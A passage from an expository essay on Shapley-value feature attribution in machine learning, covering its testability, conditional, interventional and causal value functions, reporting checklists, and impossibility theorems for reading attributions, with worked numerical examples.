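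The conclusion is therefore slightly too strong. The axioms help a reader draw some conclusions from an attribution. But a share of 1.75, or any other share in the table of splits, would have supported the same conclusion about b. Satisfying the axioms is no evidence that 1.5 is a better account of this model than 1.75, and none of the answers to the premises refutes this narrower version of the objection.

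### The theorem, the number and the claim that a feature mattered

An explanation can be false even when the theorem behind it is true, because the explanation also depends on a calculation and an interpretation, which need different tests.

A counterexample refutes a theorem, as happened with the uniqueness result in the original SHAP paper. The corrected theorem has a proof, and no experiment on a model could strengthen or weaken it.

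The computed number is wrong if it differs from the quantity the method is supposed to calculate. Kumar and colleagues compare each method's stated value function with the one its algorithm approximates. The two differ for KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose estimator. The definition fills in absent features with values that are likely given the known ones, but the algorithm fills them in as if the known and absent features were independent.

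The difference can be large. Suppose that in the data for 2a + 4ab, the two features are always equal, and both equal 1 in half the cases. Knowing either one then reveals the other, so the stated definition gives each feature 1.5. KernelSHAP would average over combinations that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = 0, and give 2 to a and 1 to b. Both pairs add up to 3, the output of 6 minus the new average of 3, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. A larger sample would not reveal it either, because the algorithm is estimating a different game.

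The claim that a feature mattered is harder to test because it can mean several things. At a = 1, b = 1, changing b to 0 lowers the output by 4, while hiding b lowers the expected output by 2. If a were 0, changing b would make no difference. Anyone can check these effects in the model, but none of them equals b's Shapley value of 1.5. Kumar and colleagues point out more generally that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

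Before anyone can test whether b "really" contributed 1.5, someone has to say what else would be true if it did. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) argues that if an explanation is an ill-defined quantity, nobody can assess whether a technique returns the correct one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, similarly argue that current methods do not address well-defined problems.

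### Untestable or wrong

Some critics say that nothing could show a Shapley attribution to be wrong, while others say that many of these attributions are wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the second criticism. It calls SHAP scores flawed and misleading, cites examples from classification, regression and differentiable models, and calls on researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The two criticisms cannot both apply to the same claim, because calling an attribution wrong requires a test that it failed.

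The paper uses a test from logic, finding the smallest sets of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction and comparing them with the SHAP scores. The two can conflict, as they do when 2a + 4ab predicts 0 at a = 0, b = 0. Knowing that a = 0 is enough to fix the output at 0, but knowing only that b = 0 is not, because the output could still be 2 if a were 1. By this standard, b is irrelevant to the prediction.

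The Shapley calculation gives b a share anyway. The expected output is 2 when nothing is known, 1 when only b = 0 is known, and 0 once a = 0 is known. The calculation therefore credits b with −1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.5, compared with −1.5 for a.

The attribution of −0.5 to b is false if it means that b helped guarantee the output, but true if it means that learning b = 0 lowers the expected output by 0.5, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be learned. A defender who chooses the second meaning avoids the refutation but can no longer use the number to identify which features guaranteed the prediction.

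The two criticisms are therefore compatible if they apply to different things. A Shapley value can be wrong only if it is miscalculated, but a claim about what it implies is sometimes wrong even when the calculation is correct. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population with a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x receives a Shapley value of +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would raise the score. But 2 is the highest possible score, and any change in x would lower the score.

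Some researchers have suggested asking subject experts to check SHAP's results. This provides an outside standard, but as with the human-drawn box around the butterfly, a mismatch may only mean that the model learned something the experts did not expect.

### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiable research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a broader version of the complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They wrote about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem most relevant to a neural network's output, and studies of single neurons, rather than Shapley values. They argued that researchers in both areas had relied too much on intuition and had not stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. In their view, attractive pictures made this worse by creating a feeling of understanding whether or not the pictures were faithful to the network. They also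 criticized the lack of measurement and the shortage of controlled experiments on whether explanations help people.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found damaging evidence against saliency maps. When they replaced networks' learned parameters with random ones, many methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that has no access to the network. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that the methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear". The maps had seemed right because edges look meaningful to people.

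Researchers have tested the intuitive assumption that a network depends on single neurons that respond strongly to one kind of input, such as cats' faces. Studies that switched neurons off got mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos point out that switching off such neurons in a finished network cannot show whether the network needed them in order to learn. In a separate study, they therefore penalized this selectivity during training. The networks largely managed without it, and some performed better.

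Their remedy is to keep strengthening a hypothesis until it makes a risky prediction. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network), which nobody can refute because "foundation" is so vague. The prediction that such neurons exist is falsifiable but weak, since they might exist and do nothing. A better prediction is that switching them off lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a pattern spread across many neurons will do more damage, so the result can favor one hypothesis over the other.

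Attributions can also be made specific enough to test. "Income was important to this decision" is vague. A stronger claim is that replacing the applicant's income with the average would change the model's forecast more than replacing any other feature with its average. The bank could run its model and find that this claim is false. But the Shapley axioms do not imply the claim, so someone has to add it.

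Leavitt and Morcos also discuss a requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. Shapley values meet it if the value function depends only on outputs. Leavitt and Morcos say more cautiously, in a workshop version of their paper, that the requirement is undesirable if a researcher cares about differences inside the networks. One network might calculate 2a + 4ab by adding the two terms and another by multiplying 2a by 1 + 2b, but their Shapley values would be the same.

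*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal processes inside neural networks. Under its definition of faithfulness, an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own. Someone who says that the network first calculates 1 + 2b could therefore be wrong even if their explanation gives the same outputs as the network.

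### Missing falsifiable claims

Moshkovitz and colleagues add evidence about how common these problems are. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined their goal. The model recorded only what the papers claimed, and its answers matched the researchers' own on 88 per cent of a small sample.

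About 56 per cent of the papers in the same survey reported experiments on faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model's behavior, so it is hard to say that nobody tests explanations. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, the problem is that different tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. They want authors to say what their explanation is for and then choose a test that suits that purpose. Their checklist includes the question of whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim.

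They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 71 per cent of whom had used feature attribution. About 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 per cent had not checked whether their explanations were correct but assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. The sample is small and mostly academic, so these percentages are rough. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) reports a similar lack of testing in medical imaging and attributes it partly to a shortage of methods for falsifying explanations.

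Moshkovitz and colleagues treat a proof that a method has some property as one kind of evaluation, alongside measurements on real models and trials with people. But they want researchers to treat the usefulness of properties such as stability as a hypothesis and test it for each task. Researchers could test the usefulness of symmetry in the same way. An experiment with loan officers could show whether attributions based on equal weights help them find a model's mistakes, although no experiment on 2a + 4ab can show that p should be 1/2.

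## The reply that a Shapley value answers the question its game defines

Defenders of Shapley values can concede that no experiment will show that all orders deserve equal weight, but deny that this matters. On this view, an attribution summarizes a model's behavior much as an average summarizes a list of numbers. People ask how a statistician calculated a town's average income, what it means and whether the median would suit them better, but they don't run an experiment to check that it is the correct average. Likewise, once someone has specified the game, the formula determines its Shapley value, and that value needs a clear meaning more than a test.

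Averages are useful partly because people know what they can infer from them. Multiplying a town's average income by its number of earners gives its total income, but the average alone is not enough to infer how many people are poor. Anyone who defends Shapley values as summaries also has to say what people can infer from them.

### The case against explainability perfectionism

Christoph Molnar, a statistician who has written a book on SHAP, argues for using imperfect explanation methods in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in his newsletter, Mindful Modeler. He uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the belief that people should not rely on explanation methods because researchers have not perfectly defined what the methods do. Molnar accepts many of the perfectionists' criticisms as guidance for research, but he thinks their attitude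 would stop anyone from ever interpreting a model. He compares it to that of a former colleague in statistical consulting, who would list the limitations of an analysis when it was time to choose one. Many papers show that some method can mislead in some scenario, but Molnar doesn't consider that enough reason to give the method up. He likewise thinks toasters have a net benefit, even though he once got an electric shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon.

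Molnar's evidence for SHAP comes from simple models. In a linear regression, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature gives a line whose slope is the coefficient. In a model that adds up one curve per feature, the SHAP values recover each curve. He also finds that different explanation methods usually give him a coherent picture of a model, though he admits this is anecdotal.

The simple models show that the software does something sensible. But they contain no interactions, and without interactions every weighting of the orders gives the same shares, at least when features are independent. The match with the coefficients therefore doesn't help us choose among the weightings that critics complain about. Molnar himself says that interpretation gets trickier once features interact. He also thinks it is hardly feasible to show whether explanation methods do more good than harm overall,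 since that would take a representative sample of all their uses and a way to measure success.

Philosophers have defended explanations made after the fact on other grounds. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares them with the explanations human experts give. Studies have found that what experts pay attention to often differs from the reasoning they report, which suggests that they reconstruct their reasons afterwards. People still trust experts whose judgments prove reliable. Oh proposes a similar standard for machine learning, called "bounded factivity", under which an approximate explanation can support scientific knowledge within limits that its users state openly. But Oh sets aside methods that do no better than random attribution, and wants researchers to test the hypotheses that an explanation suggests.

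In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) also defend explanation methods, arguing that they can help scientists understand the world as well as the model, provided that researchers make the results testable. Their example of a good explanation is the discovery of vitamin C. The naval surgeon James Lind had shown that lemons worked against scurvy, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, they could account for the failures and produce the vitamin cheaply.

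A comparable explanation of a bank's model would let someone predict where the model will go wrong. Under both defenses, attributions still need testing, but the test applies to the hypotheses people form with their help rather than to the numbers themselves.

### Variance as a payoff

The summary reply is at its most convincing in sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in the inputs of a function, such as a simulator, affects its output. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, share out the variance of the output. The value of a set of inputs S is the variance those inputs explain:

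v(S) = Var( E[f(X) | X_S] ).

This is how much learning the inputs in S reduces the expected squared error of the best prediction. For the model 2a + 4ab, with a and b independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output has a variance of 6. Knowing a explains 4 of that, knowing b explains 1, and knowing both explains all 6. Feature a adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4.5. Feature b adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5.

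This game would be useful to an engineer who can measure only one input, because the value of the coalition containing only a shows that measuring a removes 4 of the 6 units of variance. The share of 4.5 is the average of what a explains on its own and what it explains after b. No single measurement would reduce the variance by that amount, so the shares can lose part of a payoff's plain meaning.

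Owen and Prieur argue that the alternatives to Shapley shares are worse when inputs are correlated. One rival method can give negative importance to an input the function uses, ranking it below an input the function ignores, which has zero importance. It also fails when some combinations of inputs cannot occur. Shapley shares of explained variance are never negative, because learning another input cannot reduce the variance explained, and they can still be computed when some combinations are impossible. Suppose a function gives a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, which cannot both be true. Owen and Prieur concede that comparing the importance of these two facts may seem unreasonable, but the Shapley value can be used to compare them.

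Owen and Prieur also consider the function 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. Although x₁ has a far larger coefficient and variance than x₂, the two inputs get equal shares. They find this reasonable because either input alone determines the output.

By that reasoning, an input that the function never uses gets a share of the variance if it is correlated with one that the function does use, as in Il Idrissi and colleagues' example. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this undesirable. The disagreement is about whether an important input is one that carries information about the output or one that the function uses, not about the payoff or the arithmetic.

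### Conditional and interventional value functions

For single predictions, the same disagreement is between two value functions. Here x_S denotes the values of the known features, and X_R denotes those of the remaining features, which the analyst has to fill in.

The conditional value function is v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]. It averages over values of the remaining features that are likely given the known ones.

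The interventional value function, v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], draws the remaining features from the whole population, regardless of the values of the known ones.

The two agree when the features are independent. Suppose instead that the model is 2a + 4ab, that b always equals a in the data, and that both are 1 in half the records. The task is to explain the model's output of 6 at a = 1, b = 1.

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
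|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| a = 1 | 6 | 4 |
| b = 1 | 6 | 3 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 6 | 6 |

In the conditional column, knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever enters first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the interventional column, knowing a = 1 leaves b equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is the average of 2 and 6. Feature a adds 1 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second, while b adds nothing if it enters first and 2 if it enters second. The shares are therefore 2 for a and 1 for b.

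Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right. They consider a function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives x₂ a share of 0.25, although the program never reads it. They trace the mistake to confusing a feature of the world with an input to the program. The two features may always be equal in the world, but anyone can enter x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the program will return 1. They therefore think that the interventional values KernelSHAP uses as an approximation are the correct ones, and that researchers who try to bring the software closer to SHAP's conditional definition are making it worse.

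Other researchers choose between the two versions according to the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval needs interventional values. Someone studying gene expression in a type of blood cancer does better with conditional values, which identified more of the true underlying variables. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that unrealistic inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, matter little to someone who only wants to trace a model's decision boundary. Regulators might want to know how a model in use would treat such cases.

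So the choice of game can determine which question a Shapley value answers. In this example, the conditional and interventional shares each imply a claim that could have turned out to be false. If b has a conditional share of 1.5, learning b should change the expected output. An analyst can check this by comparing the average output of 6 among records with b = 1 with the overall average of 3. If b has an interventional share of 1, changing b alone should sometimes change the output, and running the model at a = 1, b = 0 confirms that it does.

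The choice of value function can also let an analyst avoid refutation. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₂ is informative about the output, but the program does not use it. An analyst who reports only that x₂ "contributed 0.25" can decide after hearing the criticism whether this meant that x₂ is informative or that the program uses it. Naming the value function first prevents this, but it also commits the analyst to that function's weaknesses.

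### Why a redundant copy changes the shares

The conditional version has a weakness raised in the case against the axioms, which is that adding a duplicate column to the data changes the shares of the original features. When a and b are independent and a third column, c, always equals b, the share of b falls from 1.5 to 0.67 and the share of a rises from 2.5 to 2.67. Kumar and colleagues derive this change from the fact that b and c carry the same information, so a coalition that contains either one has the same value as it would with both.

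Three features can enter in six orders. In two of these a comes first and adds 2. In the other four, b or c is already present, and a adds 3. So

φ(a) = 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.67.

Feature b adds something only if it enters before c. In a third of the orders it comes first of all and adds 1, and in a sixth it comes after a but before c and adds 2:

φ(b) = 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 = 0.67.

The same holds for c. The extra column has only changed how often a enters before the information in b, from half the orders to a third. With k identical columns in place of b, a comes before all of them in one order out of k + 1 and gets 3 − 1/(k + 1). With nine copies, a gets 2.9 and the nine share 1.1. The effect of weighting all orders equally therefore depends in this game on how many columns hold the same information, although equal weights are supposed to be the choice that assumes least.

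A defender can correctly reply that adding a player creates a new game, so the two sets of shares are answers to different questions. But an auditor who asks how much a model relies on race is not asking about the number of columns, and Kumar and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious when two related features should count as separate players.

### Inputs the model never met

The interventional version avoids this problem if the model never uses the extra column, because that column then gets a share of zero and the other shares don't change. But it depends on the model's output for inputs that do not occur. If b always equals a, no record has a = 1 and b = 0, yet the interventional calculation needs the model's output for that input. The three models in this table give the same output on every possible record, 0 when both features are 0 and 6 when both are 1.

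| Model | Interventional shares of a and b | Conditional shares of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + 4ab | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 6a | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 6b | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

All three fit the data equally well, so which one a training procedure finds may be an accident. Kumar and colleagues give a more realistic example in which a data scientist adds a feature X₃ that is the product of X₁ and X₂. To value the coalition of X₁ and X₂, the interventional method pairs their values with values of X₃ drawn from other records, which almost never equal the product. The model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs there are extrapolations, yet they affect the explanation of an ordinary record. Kumar and colleagues also cite 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on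 the artificial ones KernelSHAP feeds to a model, so that the explanations looked fair.

Someone debugging the program may still prefer interventional shares, since the difference between 6a and 6b will matter if a and b ever differ. If they never do, a customer seems to have little reason to care which one the program uses.

Conditional shares avoid impossible inputs, but each coalition generally needs its own estimate of how the absent features depend on the known ones. To explain the predictive model, the analyst must therefore also model the data, and errors in that data model end up in the attribution. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22.

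### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers have tried to decide how correlated features should share credit by asking which feature causes which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but drops the symmetry axiom, and averages only over orders in which known causes enter before their effects. If a causes b and the two are always equal, a gets all 3 units and b gets none. The method can use partial causal knowledge, and with none it gives ordinary Shapley values. Analysts can instead put effects before causes to emphasize immediate causes over root ones.

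Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. They attributed about 3 per cent of the accuracy to sex. They considered this significant because the model was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Someone checking the model for unfairness could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which kind of Shapley value they used.

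Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The "do" notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the features to these values rather than observing them. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. Janzing and colleagues apply the notation to the numbers entered into a program, where changing one does not change the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real-world features those numbers represent.

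For 2a + 4ab with b always equal to a, the shares now depend on why the two are equal.

| Why a and b are equal | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| a causes b | 3 | 0 |
| b causes a | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| something else causes both | 2 | 1 |

In the middle row, setting b to 1 also makes a equal to 1, which raises the expected output from 3 to 6. Setting a to 1 does not change b and raises the expected output only to 4. Feature b therefore adds 3 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second. The model and the data are the same in all three rows, so neither can show which row is right.

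Heskes and colleagues argue that people expect explanations to reflect such differences. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and the temperature is 13 degrees Celsius on both a fall day and a winter day. Interventional shares are the same for both days, although 13 degrees is cool for fall and warm for winter. Causal shares give the season credit for its effect on temperature.

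They also found that asymmetric values can change when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, even though the first has no influence on the second. Causal values with equal weights stay at 1/4. But even when the causes are known, someone must still choose the weights. Heskes and colleagues leave that choice to the context, because psychologists disagree about whether people average over possible sequences of events or mostly credit the root cause.

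Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a version with the same kind of value function and a complete causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In their example, age and education affect seniority, and all three affect salary. Conditional values treat a degree as evidence about a person's age, even though earning a degree doesn't change that person's age. Parafita and colleagues also simulated data from known equations, which let them compute the correct values. Methods that fitted the data better generally came closer to those values. They warn that their approach is sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

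Each version requires different knowledge from outside the model. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for the asymmetric and causal versions and sets out what users have to specify for them.

| Version | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|
| Interventional | a population from which to draw absent features |
| Conditional | a model of how the features depend on one another |
| Asymmetric | the same, and at least a partial order of causes and effects |
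| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | a partial causal order, and which groups of features share a hidden cause |
| do-Shapley (Parafita and colleagues) | the full causal graph, and data from which every coalition's value can be worked out |

Causal assumptions do make an attribution easier to refute. If the analyst says that a causes b, an experiment that changes a without changing b would show that the shares in the first row of the earlier table rest on a mistake. But the experiment would refute only a belief about the world, and wouldn't settle how to weight the orders once the causes are known.

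### Publishing the assumptions with the numbers

If every attribution depends on choices like these, one remedy is to publish them. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attributions. They cover:

- the model and the exact output under explanation
- what counts as a feature
- the baseline
- the value function
- how the software samples coalitions
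- which axioms hold
- the approximation error
- a check that the attributions change when someone randomizes the model
- at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability
- known weaknesses that apply to the case

Such a report can be short. One worked example describes a credit-risk model with 14 features, which the analyst explains with interventional values and 1,000 reference records. The calculation is exact, so there is no sampling error. The analyst ends by noting that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and warning that the method understates their joint effect. Readers of this report know which game produced the numbers, whereas a study that omits the value function reports what the survey calls "an underdetermined quantity".

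The survey takes the summary reply further than Molnar does. It holds that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually a poorly posed question that amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Even so, three of the ten items on its checklist require evidence from running the method, so the survey evidently doesn't treat a definition as enough. No item covers when the analyst made the choices. An analyst could try both value functions, keep the one with the more welcome result, and still fill in the whole checklist truthfully.

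### Defining importance by its purpose

Starting from the purpose would leave less room for this. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that researchers first define the quantity that suits their goal, then work out how to estimate it, and finally provide statistical guarantees, such as a limit on the rate of false discoveries. They study how features relate to an outcome across a population rather than single predictions, but the same order of work would suit both.

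They use house prices to show why a purpose is needed. The number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Someone interested in what each feature uniquely contributes would give both less weight, while someone who only wants useful predictors would have no reason to.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues do impose one requirement for every purpose, which is that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. Shapley values don't meet this requirement. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.6, only one of which affected the outcome, a Shapley-based measure gave importance to both, which is a false discovery for a scientist looking for real influences.

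The requirement has its own awkward case, when b always equals a. Neither feature then adds anything once the other is known, so both would have zero importance even if together they determined the outcome completely. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Owen and Prieur's variance shares give each of two identical features half the credit. The zeros are more useful to an engineer deciding which sensor to remove, since either can go as long as the other stays, while someone who wants to know where the information about the output comes from would do better with the halves.

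### Clear numbers and unsupported conclusions

A summary can be well defined and still not tell readers what they wanted to know. A Shapley explanation accounts for the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and Kumar and colleagues note that the baseline may not describe any possible case. When b always equals a, the model 2a + 4ab only outputs 0 or 6, but the baseline is 3. For a person who scores 6, the explanation therefore divides up a 3-point difference from a score that nobody can get.

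People also tend to prefer some contrasts to others, while a Shapley value averages them all. Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. A beetle with both mutations would still have long wings if it lacked one of them, but not if it lacked the right temperature, so people prefer to cite the temperature. The Shapley value divides the credit among all three factors, because each makes the difference in some orders. If long wings count as 1 and the baseline lacks all three factors, this is the same game as the small parliament, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The ranking agrees with Lipton's, but someone who reads only the numbers would not learn that one factor is necessary and the other two are interchangeable.

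More serious mistakes come from reading an attribution as a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists claims from published studies that no standard method supports without strong further assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the feature's attribution. This is false even for Kumar and colleagues' single-input model. Another is that a feature with a higher attribution matters more to the phenomenon being modeled. Kumar and colleagues say that Shapley values may help data scientists begin an investigation, but doubt that the values directly answer questions such as whether a model is biased or would be more accurate without a certain feature.

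Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, describe a case where this matters. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input to the model. If an analyst added gender as a player, its interventional share would be zero, because the model does not use it. Its conditional share could be positive, but that might only reflect differences in income between men and women, and it would also depend on which other columns the analyst included. Both numbers would be correct for their games. A woman who wants to know whether the lender treats her worse than a man with the same finances would learn more from comparing the limits that such men and women receive.

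## Whether attributions predict what the model will do

An applicant who learns that her savings raised her credit score will probably conclude that saving more would raise it further. This is a prediction about the model's output for a slightly different input, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Defenders who treat a Shapley value as a summary do not claim that such predictions will be correct, but their accuracy matters because many users rely on them.

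### Levels and slopes

This forecast fails for the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² from Kumar and colleagues. The model's average output is 0, so the Shapley value always equals the output. Someone at x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2, but raising x can only lower the output. The forecast also fails at other values of x.

| x | Output, and Shapley value of x | Change in output per unit as x starts to rise |
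|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | +4 |
| 0 | 1 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −4 |

The sign of the Shapley value matches the direction of change at 0 and 3 but is wrong at −1 and 2. If x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1), the sign is wrong for about 49 per cent of applicants, which is little better than chance.

The Shapley value compares the output with the population's average, but the applicant wants to compare it with the output for someone slightly different. She could get the right answer by subtracting one attribution from another. The Shapley value is 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2, and moving from 1 to 2 lowers the output by 1.

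The forecast fails in another way for Kumar and colleagues' product model, where inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1 get equal shares of an output of 1. Adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the third doubles it. A defender could point out that the equal shares are right for percentage changes when the inputs are positive, since raising any of the three by 10 per cent then has the same effect. But with inputs of −10, −1 and 0.1, the output and the shares are the same as before, and raising either of the first two inputs lowers the output.

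### A test that any reading of the attribution must pass

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that covers every way of reading attributions. Two awkward models alone don't show that the forecast usually fails, or that a cleverer reading would fail too.

They study what they call counterfactual model behavior, the outputs a model would give if one feature of a particular input moved by up to some distance δ. A user wants to decide between two possible patterns, such as the output rising with savings or falling. The user sees the attribution but not the model, and applies a rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the first pattern. The user can choose any rule, including one that also uses the input and the baseline.

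Bilodeau and colleagues score the rule by its specificity and sensitivity, as statisticians score a medical test. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first pattern when it holds, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects the first pattern when the second one holds. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models that fit the pattern in question. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Ignoring the attribution and rejecting the first pattern with probability τ gives a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which always add up to 1.

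The main theorem states that no rule can do better than this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP with interventional values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one record with such a value is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that follow either pattern near the input and are piecewise linear (made of straight pieces) elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones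 unchanged, compute piecewise linear functions, so networks of reasonable size satisfy this assumption if the patterns are also piecewise linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for interventional values and leave conditional values to future work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies a related problem, in which retraining a model can reverse the ranking of two correlated features, and reports that switching to conditional values does not help.

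### Changing the attribution from a distance

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a credit score depends only on a savings rating from 1 to 5, and each rating is equally common. The applicant has a rating of 2. (The theorem concerns continuous features, but the idea is the same.)

| Model | Score at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 | at 5 | Average | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
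| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 25 | 40 | +10 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 | +10 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. A slightly higher rating would help her under models A and C and hurt her under B and D. An attribution of 0 fits both A and B, and +10 fits both C and D, so she cannot tell from either number whether to save more.

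If her rule rejects "saving more helps" with probability r when the attribution is 0, it keeps it with probability 1 − r under model A and rejects it with probability r under model B. The worst-case specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and the sensitivity at most r, which proves the theorem.

For continuous features, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that follows the chosen pattern near the input and consists of straight lines outside that neighborhood. They then adjust the slope of one line until the average produces the attribution they want. They use linearity to extend the argument to models with many features. The construction yields infinitely many pairs of models that share an attribution but behave differently near the input, so the theorem does not depend on a single unusual case.

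### Recourse and unwanted features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, which means advising people how to get a better result. They use an easy version of this task that only requires deciding whether raising a feature would increase the output more, on average, than lowering it. The second is checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an x-ray. This task is to distinguish a model whose output does not respond to the feature from one whose output changes by at least some amount ε. In both cases, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

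Their example of the second use is a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. A small model shows why this inference is unsafe. Suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
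| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

The average output is 3. When a = 1 and b = 1, learning b first lowers the expected output from 3 to 2, and learning b after a raises it from 3 to 4. The two effects cancel, so b has a Shapley value of 0, even though changing b to 0 lowers the output from 4 to 2.

### Experiments on eight data sets

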